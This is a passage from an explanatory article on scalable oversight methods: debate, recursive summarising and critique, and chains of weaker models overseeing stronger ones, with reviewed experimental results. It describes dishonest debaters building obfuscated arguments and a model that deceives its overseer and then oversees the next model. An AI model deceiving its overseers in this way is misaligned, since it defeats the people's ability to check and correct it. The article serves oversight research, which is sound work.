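| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 57 to 64 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 57 to 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 57 to 58 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge checks six additions and the fact that 57 is 3 × 19. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough. If Alice gives the true counts from the start, Bob has no wrong count to pick.

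Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length can settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes, and it includes computations with exponentially many steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of places the judge must check in the transcript need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length.

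Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy, because real models won't play optimally. In their one experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two programs debated by choosing which pixels to reveal.

Bob can play optimally, picking the wrong half every time, only if he can count the primes himself. Unlike a proof by induction, a debate covers only the path that the debaters chose, so the judge has to trust that Bob would have found any error elsewhere.

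### How errors add up

People also make mistakes when they judge small questions. Suppose every question in a tree splits into two, and there are five levels below the top. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 judgements. If each judgement is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong, then the final answer is right with probability 0.99⁶³, or about 53%.

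| Levels below the top | Judgements | All right, at 99% each | All right, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 86% | 99% |
| 5 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 2,047 | about one in a billion | 13% |

Having several people judge each question can help a lot. If three people who are each right 99% of the time vote on each question, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The majority then gets all 63 questions in the tree right 98% of the time, using 189 judgements. If each person is right only 90% of the time, the success rate for the whole tree is 0.1% with one person per question, 17% with three and 58% with five.

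These figures assume that people make different mistakes. If each person is 99% reliable but half of their errors are ones that everybody makes, three voters get the whole tree right only 73% of the time, and adding more voters hardly helps.

The assumption that any error spoils the result may be too strict. If a conclusion depends on what most of 30 studies found, misjudging one of them will rarely matter. Debate also reduces the problem, because the judge follows only one path through the tree. If the judge makes six judgements and each is 99% likely to be correct, all six will be correct 94% of the time. But this helps only if the debaters lead the judge to the error.

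*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human mistakes in its guarantees. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever uses the method has to supply estimates of both rates, so the guarantees are only as reliable as those estimates.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested what happens when each person sees only one step of an argument. This is an example of factored cognition, which means dividing a thinking task among people who each know little about the rest of it. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. Another expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

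Each judge saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. On average, an argument had about four steps, and seven or eight people judged each.

Across 49 arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on those rules. With another reasonable choice of rules, accuracy was 59%, and 40% of the claims the method accepted were false.

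People often disagreed about the same step, so the 99% in the example above is far too optimistic for material like this. The arguments were also very shallow. Ought compared them with arguments that went straight from the quotes to the main claim. Accuracy on those simpler arguments was 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the extra level made a difference.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-3 model at OpenAI to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People rated each summary by comparing it only with the passage or summaries it was based on. Having them read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per rating.

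To test the model's summaries, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, write their own summaries and rate the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some of the human summaries, but the model's were significantly worse on average.

Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from one level to the next. A summary can be faithful to the summaries below it and still be wrong about the book. Similarly, an agent's summary can hide a guess made two levels down.

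The model could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, far fewer than later models can. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well models summarise today, but it remains a rare test of recursive oversight on a large task.

### Critiques of critiques

Reviewing a criticism of a long proof may be easier than reviewing the proof, because the critic has already pointed out the important steps. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewing keeps getting easier at higher levels, such as criticism of criticism. A critic sees two answers to a question and gives their own answer. The next person sees both answers and two such critiques, and so on.

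The 32 participants were graduates, and each task had 64 multiple-choice questions. In the last four rows of this table, models from the Qwen family wrote the answers and critiques that people judged, and the questions were harder:

| Task and source of the material | People answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
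| Maths, people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

When people judged other people's work, they did better at every level, but much of the improvement came from combining several people's efforts. The highest level requires seven pieces of work. When seven people instead answered the maths questions separately and voted, they got 85.9% right. Voting among critiques of critiques, with the same total effort, got 91.2% right. The highest level beat that by less than two questions out of 64.

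With the models' work, accuracy fell at the highest level in three of the four cases. In all four cases combined, people answered one fewer question correctly than at the previous level, so there is no sign that the extra level helped.

The experiment also doesn't test whether people can do the task when they see only one level, because each critic could see the question and all the earlier work. Wen and colleagues found that models were mostly poor at the same task. One model's critiques were right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong, so it apparently tended to accept whatever the two answers agreed on.

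### Models that oversee stronger models

Oversight can also form a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how likely such a chain is to succeed. They gave models ratings like those of chess players. If the model under oversight is ahead by d points in a given game, the overseer wins with probability

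1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The whole chain succeeds only if every step does. More steps make each gap smaller, but leave more steps that can go wrong. Suppose that the strongest model is 500 points ahead of the trusted one in general ability, and that the game favours the overseer by 200 points. With n equal steps, d is then 500/n − 200:

| Steps | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
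|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 11% |

Two steps are best here, but only barely better than one. Longer chains can help much more when the overseer has a larger advantage in the game, but a single step is best when the other side has the advantage.

The researchers had language models play four games to estimate how ability affects success. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest rate, but 51.7% is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

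Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. In a real chain, a model that deceived its overseer would become the next overseer, so one failure could make the next more likely.

### Debates with human judges

Some evidence suggests that debate helps people judge answers more accurately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments that compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model. When that model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate.

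In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result doesn't support the paper's claim that the benefit carried over. Weaker AI judges did not improve, which is a problem for plans to save people's time by having models judge most of the debates.

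Even after the debates, people were wrong over 40% of the time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate demands too much of a weak judge and proposes that the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point the judge can verify.

### Problems that don't divide neatly

All of these methods need questions that people can judge without knowing the whole. If 40 people each read one clause of a 40-clause contract, each could confirm that their clause makes sense, and nobody would notice that two clauses contradict each other. Checking every pair of clauses for contradictions would take 780 comparisons, and some problems may arise only from three or more clauses together.

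Wu and colleagues ran into this difficulty with *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the model's summary described this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. In other books, signs of love or resentment may be spread across many chapters, with each sign too minor to appear in a summary.

In Ought's experiment, one claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, so the second expert couldn't find a short quote that refuted the claim.

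More context or a better way of splitting the task would solve some of these problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that other parts will still depend on judgements that experts disagree about, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a model is deceiving its developers. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but no one yet knows whether this is true of such research.

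### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail on a problem that divides into simple parts. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could locate the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

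Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A fast test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, Alice keeps splitting the range he picked, and they will almost certainly end up at a range that contains no factor.

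Barnes and Christiano also explain how a debater can produce such an argument without special mathematics. The debater picks a plausible supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. If the debater picks ten such claims for a wrong answer, about five will be false on average. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, but can use all ten as premises.

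An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, one side says that a long argument is sound and the other says that it contains a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps at random won't settle the dispute, because it will usually miss a rare mistake.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about PSPACE, because a debater with unlimited computing power could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with real debaters, we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or if it would still hold with a few mistakes in it. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument, and that amplification has the same limit.

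One response is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version may be far too long to produce, even when the model's computation is short.

### Estimating how likely each step is

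*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and how likely they are to be true together. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and splits that one into subclaims. They repeat this, and a person judges the last subclaim. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points and Bob loses the same number.

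Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which would make the main claim certainly false. If Alice picks a subclaim, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it was only ten percentage points too low. She gains little because she doesn't know which of his estimates is far off.

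The researchers prove that a dishonest Alice can't do well on average against a suitable Bob, even if her argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest Alice can always win, but only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. The stability parameter ρ is 4 here. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to be false.

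The method therefore rejects some true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the method can't distinguish a true claim that has only unstable arguments from a false one. They also consider stability a natural requirement when the evidence depends on imprecise human judgements.

The computing power required could be another obstacle. Bob needs more than Alice by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. With six subclaims, 2³ᑫ is 262,144. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks with depth. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, it is 1/4,096 of a point, and making Bob accurate enough to protect such a small reward multiplies the computing power he needs by about another 17 million. These figures come from an upper bound, so a better method might need much less. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents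 a newer protocol for the same kind of problem.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The new proof still assumes the person's final judgement is correct. It doesn't show that training would lead models to play this way, or that the questions people most need to settle have stable arguments. A long mathematical proof is usually unstable, since a single false step can ruin it. A proof checker can examine every step of such a proof, but no such checker exists for a long argument in ordinary language.
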